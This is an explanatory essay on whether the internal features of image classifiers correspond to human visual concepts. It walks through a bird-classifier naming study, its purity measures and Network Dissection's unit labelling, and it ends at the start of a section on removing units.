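# Do Single Network Features Match Human Visual Concepts, and Should Explanations Skip the Features?

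## Features, visual concepts and two ways to explain a decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as species of birds or types of rooms. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute an answer through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses numbers called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the answers on example pictures are mostly right. No one gives the network a rule such as "albatrosses have long hooked beaks". A trained network may rely on something like that rule or on the colour of the sea behind the bird, and its accuracy alone does not show which.

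Interpretability research tries to explain why a network makes a particular decision. This is difficult partly because a network computes with thousands of internal quantities, which researchers call features, while people describe pictures with concepts such as "beak" or "striped". To explain a classifier's decision, researchers have to either translate its features into concepts or explain the decision without using the features.

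### From pixels to a class score

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer processes these numbers, the second processes the output of the first, and so on. Each layer consists of units, also known as neurons. A unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Its output, called its activation, is this total, or zero if the total is negative. In a convolutional network, a design suited to images, a unit repeats its calculation at every position in the picture. This produces a map of activations, with high values wherever the picture contains the pattern that the unit's weights match.

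The patterns grow more complicated from layer to layer. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the classifier InceptionV1 and found units for edges and curves in the early layers, and units for wheels and floppy ears in the later ones. One unit that responds to cars has weights that favour windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. They acknowledge that many researchers doubt these interpretations and think people have misunderstood units that only look meaningful.

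The last step is simple enough to do by hand. In the design that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) describe in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, the network averages each unit's map over all positions, which leaves one number per unit. It then multiplies each of these numbers by a weight that belongs to the class in question and adds up the products:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the activation of feature i and wᵢ is its weight for the class. Each class has its own weights and so gets its own score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there are only two classes, with scores of 7 and 5, their probabilities are about 88% and 12%.

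The weighted sum is attractive for explanation because feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. This holds only for features that feed directly into the sum. A unit ten layers earlier affects the score through all the layers in between, including every place where a negative total becomes zero, so its contribution is much harder to state.

### Features and concepts

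Olah and colleagues define a feature in their glossary as a function that returns one number for a given input. A feature can be a single unit or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units in a layer, such as 0.8 times one unit's activation plus 0.6 times another's. A single unit is a direction with only one nonzero weight.

Researchers look beyond single units because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping combinations of units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) explain in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that if this is right, single units may respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns, so it makes sense to learn a better set of directions from the layer's activations. Such a set is called a dictionary. A common tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder, a small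 network that rebuilds each activation pattern from a few active features, called latents.

A visual concept is a group of images or image regions that people recognise as having something in common, usually something they can name. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) lists desirable properties of concepts instead of defining them exactly, on the grounds that an exact definition is hard to give. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own, and roughly the same thing to different people. They should also look similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts. A patch of black and white stripes meets these criteria, but a single pixel does not, because it has no meaning on its own.

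Papers do not always distinguish "feature" from "concept". *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept" for the features its model learns, so the "yellow" concept that contributes 4.3% of a school bus score is a learned feature with a human label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a text description and a "unit" as any single number computed from the input, including directions. The loose usage matters only when asking whether learned features match human concepts, because using the same name for both makes that question hard to state.

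A feature in a bird classifier matches the concept of a beak one-to-one if it is active only on beaks and no other feature carries information about beaks. This standard is demanding because a second feature that detects beaks seen from the front would break the match, even if the first feature is active only on beaks.

Features can fail to match concepts one-to-one in two basic ways. In a one-to-many match, one feature responds to several concepts, for example to beaks in some photographs and to eyes in others. Such a feature is usually called polysemantic when people see no connection between the concepts. In a many-to-one match, several features share one concept. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, give the example of "striped belly", which a network may divide between a feature for stripes and a feature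 for the belly region. Neither feature tracks striped bellies well by itself. The two mismatches can also occur together, since the feature for stripes may also respond to striped wings.

### Two ways to explain the same score

A small calculation shows why the type of match matters. If a class score is the weighted sum of two features, x₁ and x₂, with weights 2 and 1, then a photograph with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 has a score of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. Feature x₁ contributes 6 of the 7.

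An explanation through features identifies the features that drove the decision and then gives the meaning of each. If x₁ matches "beak" one to one, the explanation is simply that most of the score came from the beak. If x₁ is instead active on beaks in some images and on eyes in others, "x₁ contributed 6" is still arithmetically correct but has no single meaning. Calling the feature "beak" is wrong for some of the images, and calling it "beak or eye" doesn't tell the reader which of the two mattered in this one.

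A direct concept explanation leaves out the features and states how much each concept contributed to the score. "The beak contributed 6" means the same thing however the network distributes the computation across its features. The weighted sum doesn't give this number, so it has to be measured. One way is to cover the beak, run the network again and see how far the score falls. If it falls from 7 to 1, the beak contributed 6.

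The beak can also affect the score through more than one feature. Suppose that covering the beak lowers x₁ from 3 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 0. The score falls to 2, so the beak contributed 5 points, 4 through x₁ and 1 through x₂. If the explanation names no other concept, the remaining 2 points are its residual, the part of the score that its concepts do not account for.

Real explanations of this type are longer. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows one for a scene classifier that labelled a photograph "bedroom". It lists 37 concepts, starting with +4.2 for bed, −1.5 for coffee table and +1.3 for sky. Explanations like this come from a set of photographs in which people have marked the objects. A statistical procedure finds the weights that best predict the classifier's answer from the marked objects alone, and no unit of the network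 appears in the result.

### A misleading name or a false story

The quality of an explanation through features depends on how well the features are named. Most methods name a feature after what the pictures that activate it most strongly have in common. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) points out a weakness in this procedure, which is that the pictures also contain other things that tend to appear alongside whatever the feature responds to. In *LINE* (2026), which describes an automated naming method, one unit was first labeled "pool table", but further rounds of testing with generated images showed that it responds more strongly to weightlifting.

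The name a unit gets also depends on the choice of pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 units of one network twice, using the same method with two different collections of labelled photographs, and 60 of the units got very different names. One was named "pool table" with the first collection and "horse" with the second. Some of these units may be polysemantic, which would make both names half right, but the rival name usually scored below the method's threshold for a match.

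Direct concept explanations use concepts that people chose, so they are easy to understand, but they can describe something the network did not compute. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

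When the method used one collection of photographs, its explanation for the scene classifier's answer "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With the other collection, the explanation consisted of plaything and road. The classifier was the same both times, so at least one explanation is badly incomplete. The method finds objects whose presence correlates with the classifier's answer, and those correlations depend on the photographs.

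Explanations through features can also be unfaithful. The statement "x₁ contributed 6" is exactly faithful to the last step of the calculation, but the explanation loses that faithfulness when someone gives x₁ a name that does not fit the feature.

Faithfulness is easier to define than to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation looks right, since someone who could judge that would not need the explanation. They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so it makes more sense to ask whether it is faithful enough for its purpose. The usual tests alter the network or the image. *FACE* (2025) removes the supposedly most important concepts from the network's internal representation, one after another, and records how far accuracy drops. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) reports tests that mask the image regions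 belonging to a concept and check whether the response to that concept changes. The results varied by concept, which is a reason to check each one individually.

An explanation can score well on a test and still be wrong about how the model reaches its decision. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes an explanation that produces the same outputs as the model from one that also matches its internal steps. In bird photographs, a visible beak nearly always comes with a visible eye, so a rule based on beaks could reproduce the classifier's answers almost perfectly even if the network used only eyes. Covering the beak would expose this error, but other tests rest on other assumptions and can lead to other conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as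 an open problem.

### Precision, recall and F1

Judging whether a feature matches a concept such as "beak" partly involves counting the pictures in which the feature is active, the concept is present, or both. Human labels show whether the concept is present. Deciding whether the feature is active requires a cut-off. Klotz and colleagues count any activation above zero, while Oikarinen and colleagues count only the highest activations, for instance the top 5%. This sorts the pictures into four groups, three of which matter here. True positives (TP) are pictures where the feature is active and the concept is present. False positives (FP) are pictures where the feature is active but the concept is absent. False negatives (FN) are pictures where the concept is present but the feature is inactive.

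- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the feature's active pictures that contain the concept.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of the concept's pictures on which the feature is active.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which combines the two and is high only when both are high.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. When the two differ, F1 is closer to the lower one than an ordinary average would be. A feature with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 has an average of about 0.5 but an F1 of about 0.02.

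Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three and inactive on the rest. Four candidate names for the unit score as follows.

| Name for the unit | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 |
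| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Precision alone doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because everything that activates the unit is both, and recall alone doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog". F1 is highest for "pet", the right name. A related measure, intersection over union (IoU), equals TP / (TP + FP + FN). It always ranks candidates in the same order as F1, but its values are lower when the match is imperfect.

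Precision and recall swap values if one treats the concept as a prediction of the feature instead of the other way round. Oikarinen and colleagues use this convention in their version of the example, where "animal" has perfect recall and a precision of 0.5. F1 and IoU are the same under both conventions.

Relying on precision alone has misled people about how selective units are. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compares several measures on the units of AlexNet, an early and influential classifier, and finds that precision greatly overstated the units' selectivity. The most selective units missed many examples of their object, responded to many pictures without it, or both.

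A high F1 does not prove a match either. Klotz and colleagues warn that a feature can correlate with a concept because of the background or because two things tend to occur together. A feature for open water might score well as a detector of webbed feet. F1 also depends only on when a feature is active, so it doesn't measure how much the feature contributed to any decision.

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five people to name the features of a bird classifier whose class score was a weighted sum of the kind described above. They wanted to know how closely individual features matched the concepts people saw in them, and suggested that if they matched poorly, one might explain the network's decisions directly in terms of the concepts. Do single features in any image classifier match single visual concepts? Where they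 do not, should an explanation skip the features and give each concept's contribution to the decision?

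## Five people name the features of a bird classifier

The photographs in the naming study came from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a standard collection for testing whether a classifier can tell similar species apart. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, according to Caltech, which hosts it. Each photograph comes with a box around the bird, the locations of 15 body parts, and yes-or-no labels for 312 attributes such as belly colour. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used the photographs of 12 species but not the part and attribute labels, because they wanted people to form their own concepts. Network Dissection, an earlier method for naming units, can only find concepts that someone has already labelled.

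### Compressing 4,096 units into five features

The bird classifier has a layer of 4,096 units shortly before its final scores. A list of 4,096 contributions would not help anyone understand a decision, so the researchers first compressed the layer with an explanation network. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017) introduced this small add-on to a trained classifier in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*. It passes the 4,096 activations through layers of 800 and 100 units to produce five numbers called X-features, whose weighted sum approximates the classifier's score for one species. Each species needs its own explanation network with its own five X-features. Qi and colleagues chose five because further X-features ended up with zero weight.

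Training adjusts the explanation network to make the sum of three penalties as small as possible. Leaving out some minor terms that keep the weights small, the sum is:

loss = mean (ŝ − s)² + β · mean log(1 + qQₖ) + η · mean cos²(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first penalty, for unfaithfulness, compares the explanation network's score ŝ with the classifier's score s, averaged over the training photographs. Without the other two penalties, the network could make one X-feature equal to the score, which would be perfectly faithful but explain nothing.

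The second penalty rules this out by making the network rebuild the original layer from the five X-features. Qₖ is the average squared error in rebuilding unit k. Because of the logarithm, very large errors are penalized only a little more than moderate ones. If q is 1, an error of 1 gives a penalty of 0.69 and an error of 100 gives 4.6. Training can therefore leave units unrelated to the species poorly rebuilt and concentrate on the rest. The third penalty is high when the activations of two X-features rise and fall together over the training photographs, which pushes the X-features to differ. The constants β, η and q set the balance.

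Hamidi-Haines and colleagues describe the second aim as having only a few X-features active in each photograph, but the formula does not require this. Qi and colleagues point out that their sparsity applies to the units the network rebuilds, whereas a conventional sparse autoencoder limits how many of its own features are active.

The compression approximated the real score closely. On test photographs, the approximate score was off by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to about 50, and using it in place of the real score left 99.99% of the classifier's answers unchanged. A short list of single units could not replace the layer. When Qi and colleagues approximated the score with a weighted sum of selected original units, the average error was about 1, even with 232 units per species.

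The drawback is that an X-feature is a nonlinear mixture of thousands of units, computed by an add-on that the classifier does not use. If X-features match human concepts badly, the classifier's own units might match those concepts better or worse.

None of the three penalties rewards an X-feature for standing for only one thing. Qi and colleagues found an X-feature for the downy woodpecker that highlighted the red spot on the head in males and stripes on the head and body in females, which lack the spot. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same laboratory, explains why training allows this. Suppose half the photographs of a species show sign A, the other half show sign B, and either is enough to identify it. A single X-feature that means "A or B" predicts the score perfectly and overlaps with no other X-feature, so splitting it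 in two would not reduce the loss. The retrospective describes the problem as common in the laboratory's experiments. No one had a good automatic measure of whether a person would see a feature as standing for one thing, so the group decided to ask people.

### From a score to a region of the photograph

Each X-feature is a number, so the researchers had to turn it into something visible before people could name it. They first discarded the X-features that hardly mattered. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of positive contributions that made up at least 90% of the positive total, and called these the significant activations. If the five contributions are 30, 12, 5, 2 and −4, the positive ones add up to 49, and 90% of that is 44.1. The first two add up to only 42, so the third is also needed, giving three significant activations. The rule ignores negative contributions, so the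 explanations leave out evidence against a species.

The researchers then turned each significant activation into a region map, a copy of the photograph that highlights the area responsible for the activation. They made these maps with Excitation Backprop, which starts at the X-feature and works backwards through the network to the pixels. At each layer, it divides the credit for the activation among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions.

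The annotators saw only these maps, so the study depends on the maps being right, and there is reason to doubt that they were. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf tested Excitation Backprop and several related methods by replacing the weights in a network's later layers with random ones. A map that explains the network's decision should change when those weights change, but the maps from nearly all of these methods did not depend on the later layers. This happens because each backward step of Excitation Backprop multiplies the credit by a table of non-negative numbers, and a long chain of such multiplications turns almost any starting point into nearly the same pattern. Qi and colleagues used a contrastive version of the method, so the result may not fully apply to their maps. Even so, the retrospective acknowledges that Excitation Backprop "was not always reliable"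 and that maps of this kind tend to highlight strong edges whether or not the classifier uses them.

Some evidence also supports the maps. Qi and colleagues blacked out everything the five maps did not highlight, filled the gaps with an automatic retouching program, and ran the classifier again. Its accuracy over 30 species fell only from 88% to 84%. When they used a single map of the final score instead of the five X-feature maps, accuracy fell to 67%. Together, the five maps therefore cover most of the image content the classifier needs. The test doesn't establish that each map correctly represents its own X-feature, which the naming study needed.

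The maps are also blurry. Qi and colleagues measured how each X-feature's highlighting was distributed over the 15 marked body parts and found it equivalent to an even spread over about seven. Six of the 15 parts lie close together on the head, so a map centred on the eye easily spills over to the beak. Maps of the original 4,096 units were equally spread out, so the compression did not cause the blur.

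### Sorting the maps

The 12 species had 691 photographs and 1,502 significant activations, or about 2.2 per photograph. Most species had 60 photographs, about as many as CUB contains for any one species, so the researchers probably included some that they had also used to train the explanation networks.

Five annotators worked through the maps one species at a time. They saw all the maps for a species together, not separated by X-feature. They grouped maps that seemed to show the same thing and named each group as they liked. They could merge groups, move maps between them and leave out maps that made no sense to them. The researchers asked them not to create groups for only one or two photographs, and deleted the few groups that broke this rule. In this study, a visual concept is one of these groups.

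For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the significant activations unnamed. Some of these maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background. Others were clear but had too few similar maps to form a group. The annotators largely agreed on which maps to leave out. The most common outcome was that all five people named an activation, and the second most common was that nobody did.

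Most photographs had at least one named activation, but most annotators named every activation in fewer than half of the photographs. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues attribute this to photographs in which one activation dominates and the weaker ones are hard to recognise. But the figure would be similar even without that effect. If a photograph has two significant activations and each independently has a 70% chance of being named, both are named 49% of the time.

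The names make it possible to summarise how the classifier recognises a species. One annotator's names gave the following results:

- For the Laysan albatross, 57% of the photographs had the explanation "eye" and "close wing" (a closed wing). Another 10% had "close wing" alone.
- For the green jay, 65% had "throat" and "forehead", and 18% had "throat" alone.
- For the crested auklet there was no dominant pattern. "Crown", "wing", and "beak" together with "wing" each accounted for 25%.
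- For the black-capped vireo, 88% had "eye" and nothing else.

The researchers hoped for findings like the vireo result. Someone who doubts that an eye is enough to identify a vireo would now have a reason to distrust the classifier, while a bird expert might conclude that the eye really is distinctive. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also say that the network looked only at the eye area, but this claim is too strong. The 51 vireo photographs had 81 significant activations in total, so some of the photographs explained by "eye" alone must have had a second activation, which the annotator either also called "eye" or left unnamed. The maps around the eye may also include parts of the head.

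### Purity in both directions

The researchers measured how well X-features and concepts corresponded with purity, a measure used to evaluate clustering, the sorting of items into groups. They calculated it in two directions. For concept-to-feature purity, they found the X-feature that produced the most activations for each concept and counted those activations. They then added up the counts for all the concepts and divided the total by the number of named activations. Feature-to-concept purity is the same calculation with the roles exchanged, using the most common concept for each X-feature.

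Suppose an annotator has named 20 activations from two X-features:

| | Beak | Eye | Wing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Feature B | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

Feature A accounts for most of the beaks (8) and all of the eyes (4), and feature B accounts for all of the wings (7). Concept-to-feature purity is therefore (8 + 4 + 7) / 20 = 19/20, or 0.95. The most common concept is "beak" for feature A (8) and "wing" for feature B (7), so feature-to-concept purity is (8 + 7) / 20 = 15/20, or 0.75. This second score is lower mainly because feature A covers both beaks and eyes.

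Feature-to-concept purity is also the share of named activations for which the name would be right if someone permanently named each feature after the concept it most often stood for. For example, the name "beak" is wrong for four of feature A's 12 activations.

The next table gives both purities for each species, averaged over the five annotators. Species are ordered by number of significant activations per photograph.

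| Species | Significant activations per photograph | Concept-to-feature purity | Feature-to-concept purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern fulmar | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Black-capped vireo | 1.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Laysan albatross | 1.97 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Red-winged blackbird | 2.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Green-tailed towhee | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Elegant tern | 2.07 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Black tern | 2.08 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
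| Mallard | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Crested auklet | 2.45 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Brewer's blackbird | 2.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Common tern | 2.83 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Green jay | 2.93 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Mean of the 12 species | 2.18 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The means in the last row differ from the published ones. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues print an average for each annotator, and these range from 0.65 to 0.67 for concept-to-feature purity and from 0.48 to 0.58 for feature-to-concept purity. All ten figures are too low. Within rounding, each is the sum over the 12 species divided by 13. The first annotator's concept-to-feature values, for example, add up to 8.54, which gives 0.71 when divided by 12 and the printed 0.66 when divided by 13. (The figure of 1.59 for the vireo is also a correction. The paper prints 1.49, but 81 activations in 51 photographs come to 1.59.)

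The corrected means are higher but lead to the same conclusion. If each X-feature had one permanent name, that name would be wrong for about 43% of the named activations. Matching each concept to one X-feature works better, but about 29% of activations still come from an X-feature other than their concept's main one. Concept-to-feature purity was clearly higher than feature-to-concept purity for nine of the 12 species, equal for both blackbirds, and lower for the green jay.

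### Whether the annotators saw the same concepts

Low purity would mean little if the annotators had grouped the maps arbitrarily, so the researchers compared the groups of every pair of annotators. They counted the activations that each group of one annotator shared with each group of the other, then looked for the pairing of groups that covered the most shared activations.

A 2019 workshop version by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues includes an example with 56 activations that both annotators named. One annotator's "wing" shared 23 activations with the other's "open wing". The two "eye" groups shared 12, and "beak" and "nose" shared 7. Pairing the groups one-to-one in this way covers 42 of the 56 activations, an agreement of 0.75. If a group can match several of the other annotator's smaller groups, as when one person's "eye" corresponds to another's "eye", "head" and "head and wing", the pairing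 covers 54 of the 56, or 0.96.

Over all species and pairs of annotators, agreement averaged 0.78 with one-to-one matching and 0.91 when splits were allowed. The annotators mostly saw the same distinctions, and much of their disagreement was about how finely to draw them.

The annotators agreed less on names than on how to group the maps. The researchers checked whether matched groups had names with the same meaning, counting "beak" and "nose" as equivalent. Average agreement was only 0.57, ranging from 0.30 for the green-tailed towhee to 0.98 for the red-winged blackbird. The average rose to 0.98 when the researchers also accepted pairs in which one name covered part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye". This test is lenient because a name that lists several body parts will match many others. Some names, such as "multiple parts captured", were too vague to compare. An explanation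 in one annotator's words may therefore mislead someone else, even if both would have grouped the maps similarly.

The level of detail also affects purity. An annotator who divides "wing" into "open wing" and "closed wing" will tend to lower feature-to-concept purity and raise concept-to-feature purity, although the X-features stay the same. The fourth annotator may have used fewer, broader groups than the others for the common tern. Their feature-to-concept purity for this species was 0.55, compared with 0.31 to 0.35 for the other four, and their concept-to-feature purity was the lowest of the five.

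### Does poor correspondence favour direct explanations?

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did not return to their proposal for direct explanations after measuring the purities. They commented that one-to-many matches were to be expected, because a species often has only two or three significant X-features and more concepts than that.

This is partly because there are fewer X-features than concepts. If an annotator uses five concepts and only two X-features are active, at least three concepts cannot be the main concept of any feature, and their activations all count as errors. A network with more features might match the same concepts much better. But the shortage of features doesn't fully explain the albatross scores. In the albatross summary, "eye" appears in 43 photographs, "close wing" in 40, and three other concepts in 12 altogether. If each appearance stands for one activation, two X-features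 that separated eyes cleanly from closed wings would reach a feature-to-concept purity of 83/95, or 0.87. None of the five annotators got above 0.51 for this species. Either the albatross X-features mix eyes and wings, or the region maps make it look as if they do.

A high purity can be just as hard to interpret, because one X-feature may dominate. The Northern fulmar has the highest concept-to-feature purity, at 0.90, and also the fewest significant activations, 73 in 60 photographs. If the same X-feature was significant in every photograph, it produced 60 of the 73 activations. The purity would then be at least 60/73, or 0.82, however the annotator grouped all 73. Across the 12 species, concept-to-feature purity falls as the number of significant activations per photograph rises, with a correlation of about −0.83. The correlation for feature-to-concept purity is much weaker, about −0.33.

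The study lacks a chance baseline, meaning the purity that random grouping would produce. If we randomly shuffle the names in the example with 20 activations, keeping the totals for each feature and each concept, concept-to-feature purity averages about 0.65 and feature-to-concept purity about 0.49. The observed values of 0.95 and 0.75 are well above this, so the features carry information about the concepts. But most of the gap between the two directions also appears in the shuffled data, because there are three concepts and two features. The same may be true of the gap between the study's 0.71 and 0.57.

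The Stanford NLP Group warns in its textbook chapter on clustering that high purity is easy to achieve with many groups, and that purity reaches 1 if every item has its own group. It recommends normalised mutual information when the number of groups matters. This measures how well an item's group in one sorting helps predict its group in the other, and penalises large numbers of groups. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues did not report normalised mutual information.

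The purities cover only the named activations, which is another bias that probably makes the match look better than it was. The 20% to 40% of activations that annotators found unrecognisable do not count as mismatches, although an X-feature that often highlights the edge of the picture clearly does not match a bird part.

The results are therefore a good reason not to give each X-feature a permanent name. They are weaker evidence about features in general, because X-features are few, come from an add-on, and were shown to the annotators through unreliable maps. They also don't show whether a direct explanation would be better. To establish that it is, researchers would have to show that the contributions of the concepts can be measured faithfully, and a poor match between features and concepts makes this no easier or harder.

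The naming procedure partly avoids the problem because annotators name each activation separately. Feature A can be "beak" in one photograph and "eye" in the next, and both explanations can be correct. It also doesn't matter if two X-features share a concept, since their activations can go into the same group.

The explanations still depend on the X-features, whose contributions determine which activations are significant. A concept that affects the score a little through each of several X-features may never pass the 90% rule. If one X-feature responds to both the beak and the eye in the same photograph, its contribution cannot be divided between them, and the annotator has to choose one name or write "eye and beak". Unlike direct concept explanations, these explanations only name the concepts, without showing how much each one contributed. Because the names belong to particular activations,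 a new photograph has no explanation until a person looks at its maps or someone builds a program to assign the names.

The researchers later stopped asking how X-features and concepts correspond. The 2019 workshop version omits that question and both sets of purities but keeps the results on coverage and agreement. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2021) again had people group image regions freely in a larger follow-up with two recognition tasks, *User-Guided Global Explanations for Deep Image Recognition*. They reported how often each combination of concepts accounted for the classifier's decisions. Participants needed only a few concepts and agreed substantially on what they were.

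## Labelling single units, and finding the units behind one concept

The X-features in the bird study were not the classifier's own units. Two research groups tested such units directly, using the same collection of labelled photographs. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, searched for the concept that best fitted each unit. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, did the reverse, searching for the units that represented each concept.

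The collection, called Broden, has more than 60,000 photographs and labels for 1,197 concepts, which are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing collections. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The pixels with a given label make up that concept's mask. A unit that responds to something outside this fixed vocabulary, such as the corner of a room, cannot get the right label.

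### From a unit to a label

Network Dissection labels a unit in four steps:

1. Run the network on every photograph in Broden and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of these positions.
3. Enlarge the unit's map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels where the activation is above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the mask of each concept by calculating the intersection over union (IoU) for the whole collection.

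This IoU is calculated as before, but with pixels instead of pictures. It is the overlap of the two areas divided by their union. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the masks for "lamp" cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they label the unit with the one that has the highest IoU.

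This cut-off is low. In the lamp example, an overlap of 154 pixels would be enough to meet it, which is about 15% of the pixels the unit marks and 5% of the lamp pixels.

The cut-off is low partly because of the fixed threshold, which makes each unit mark about 0.5% of the pixels, however common its concept is. If lamps covered 5% of all pixels, even a unit that marked only lamps could get an IoU of at most 0.5/5, or 0.1. If lamps covered only 0.5%, a unit could get 0.1 with just 18% of its marked pixels on lamps. Two units with the same IoU can therefore differ widely in precision.

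Bau and colleagues checked the labels with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers saw the 15 image regions that activated a unit most strongly and judged whether a label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people had agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. For these units, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there.

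### How many units got a label

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba (2017) counted the units that detected objects in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and of ResNet, a much deeper network. They compared versions trained on ImageNet, whose photographs each show one main object, with versions trained on Places, which contains scenes such as kitchens and coasts.

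| Network | Training photographs | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 |

Slightly under a third of AlexNet's 256 units detected an object after training on Places. Some of the others passed the cut-off for a texture, a scene or another kind of concept. ResNet had many more detectors but also much more duplication. Its Places version had about nine units for each object, so even if every label were right, several units would match the same object.

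The kind of concept a unit matches depends on its layer. Of the AlexNet units that people could describe, 55 of 57 in the first layer matched colours or textures, while 114 of 194 in the fifth matched objects. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found a similar progression in VGG-16, another scene classifier. Its last convolutional layer had units for 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of object part, compared with 28 and 25 two layers earlier.

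The 2020 study changed the method by marking the top 1% of positions instead of the top 0.5%, and by taking its masks from a segmentation model, a program that outlines objects automatically. Using the model allowed the study to include photographs that nobody had labelled by hand, but the model's outlines of objects had an average IoU of only 23.4% with human ones. Some low scores may therefore reflect the model's mistakes.

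The training task also affects which concepts appear. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour units, which makes sense because its input contained no colour. Networks trained on scenes had more object detectors than those trained on objects, probably because recognising a scene requires recognising several objects in it.

Bau and colleagues tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and found detectors for many more concepts, although the network's accuracy hardly changed. Increasing the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. Having more features than the bird study's five per species therefore helps, but does not guarantee a feature for every concept.

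### Rotating the axes

A layer's units are only one way of writing down its activations. With two units a and b, we could instead rotate the axes and record r₁ = 0.8a + 0.6b and r₂ = −0.6a + 0.8b. If a is 5 and b is 0, then r₁ is 4 and r₂ is −3. The rotation loses no information, since 0.8r₁ − 0.6r₂ gives back a = 5 and 0.6r₁ + 0.8r₂ gives back b = 0. Adjusting the next layer's weights can undo it.

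Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than random combinations of units do. Earlier researchers had reported that the two looked equally meaningful, which would imply that almost any direction yields a concept and that single units are not special. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and repeated the labelling, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

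The rotation barely affected the network's accuracy. In a longer account of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained AlexNet's later layers on rotated and unrotated activations, and accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can therefore be about equally accurate whether or not its units match concepts.

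Bau concluded from the rotation test that networks seem to be "trying to approximate getting a grandmother neuron" (MIT News, 2017). In neuroscience, a grandmother neuron is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The test supports a weaker claim, that units match Broden's concepts better than random directions do. A direction chosen to fit a concept could still match it much better than any unit.

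### Removing units

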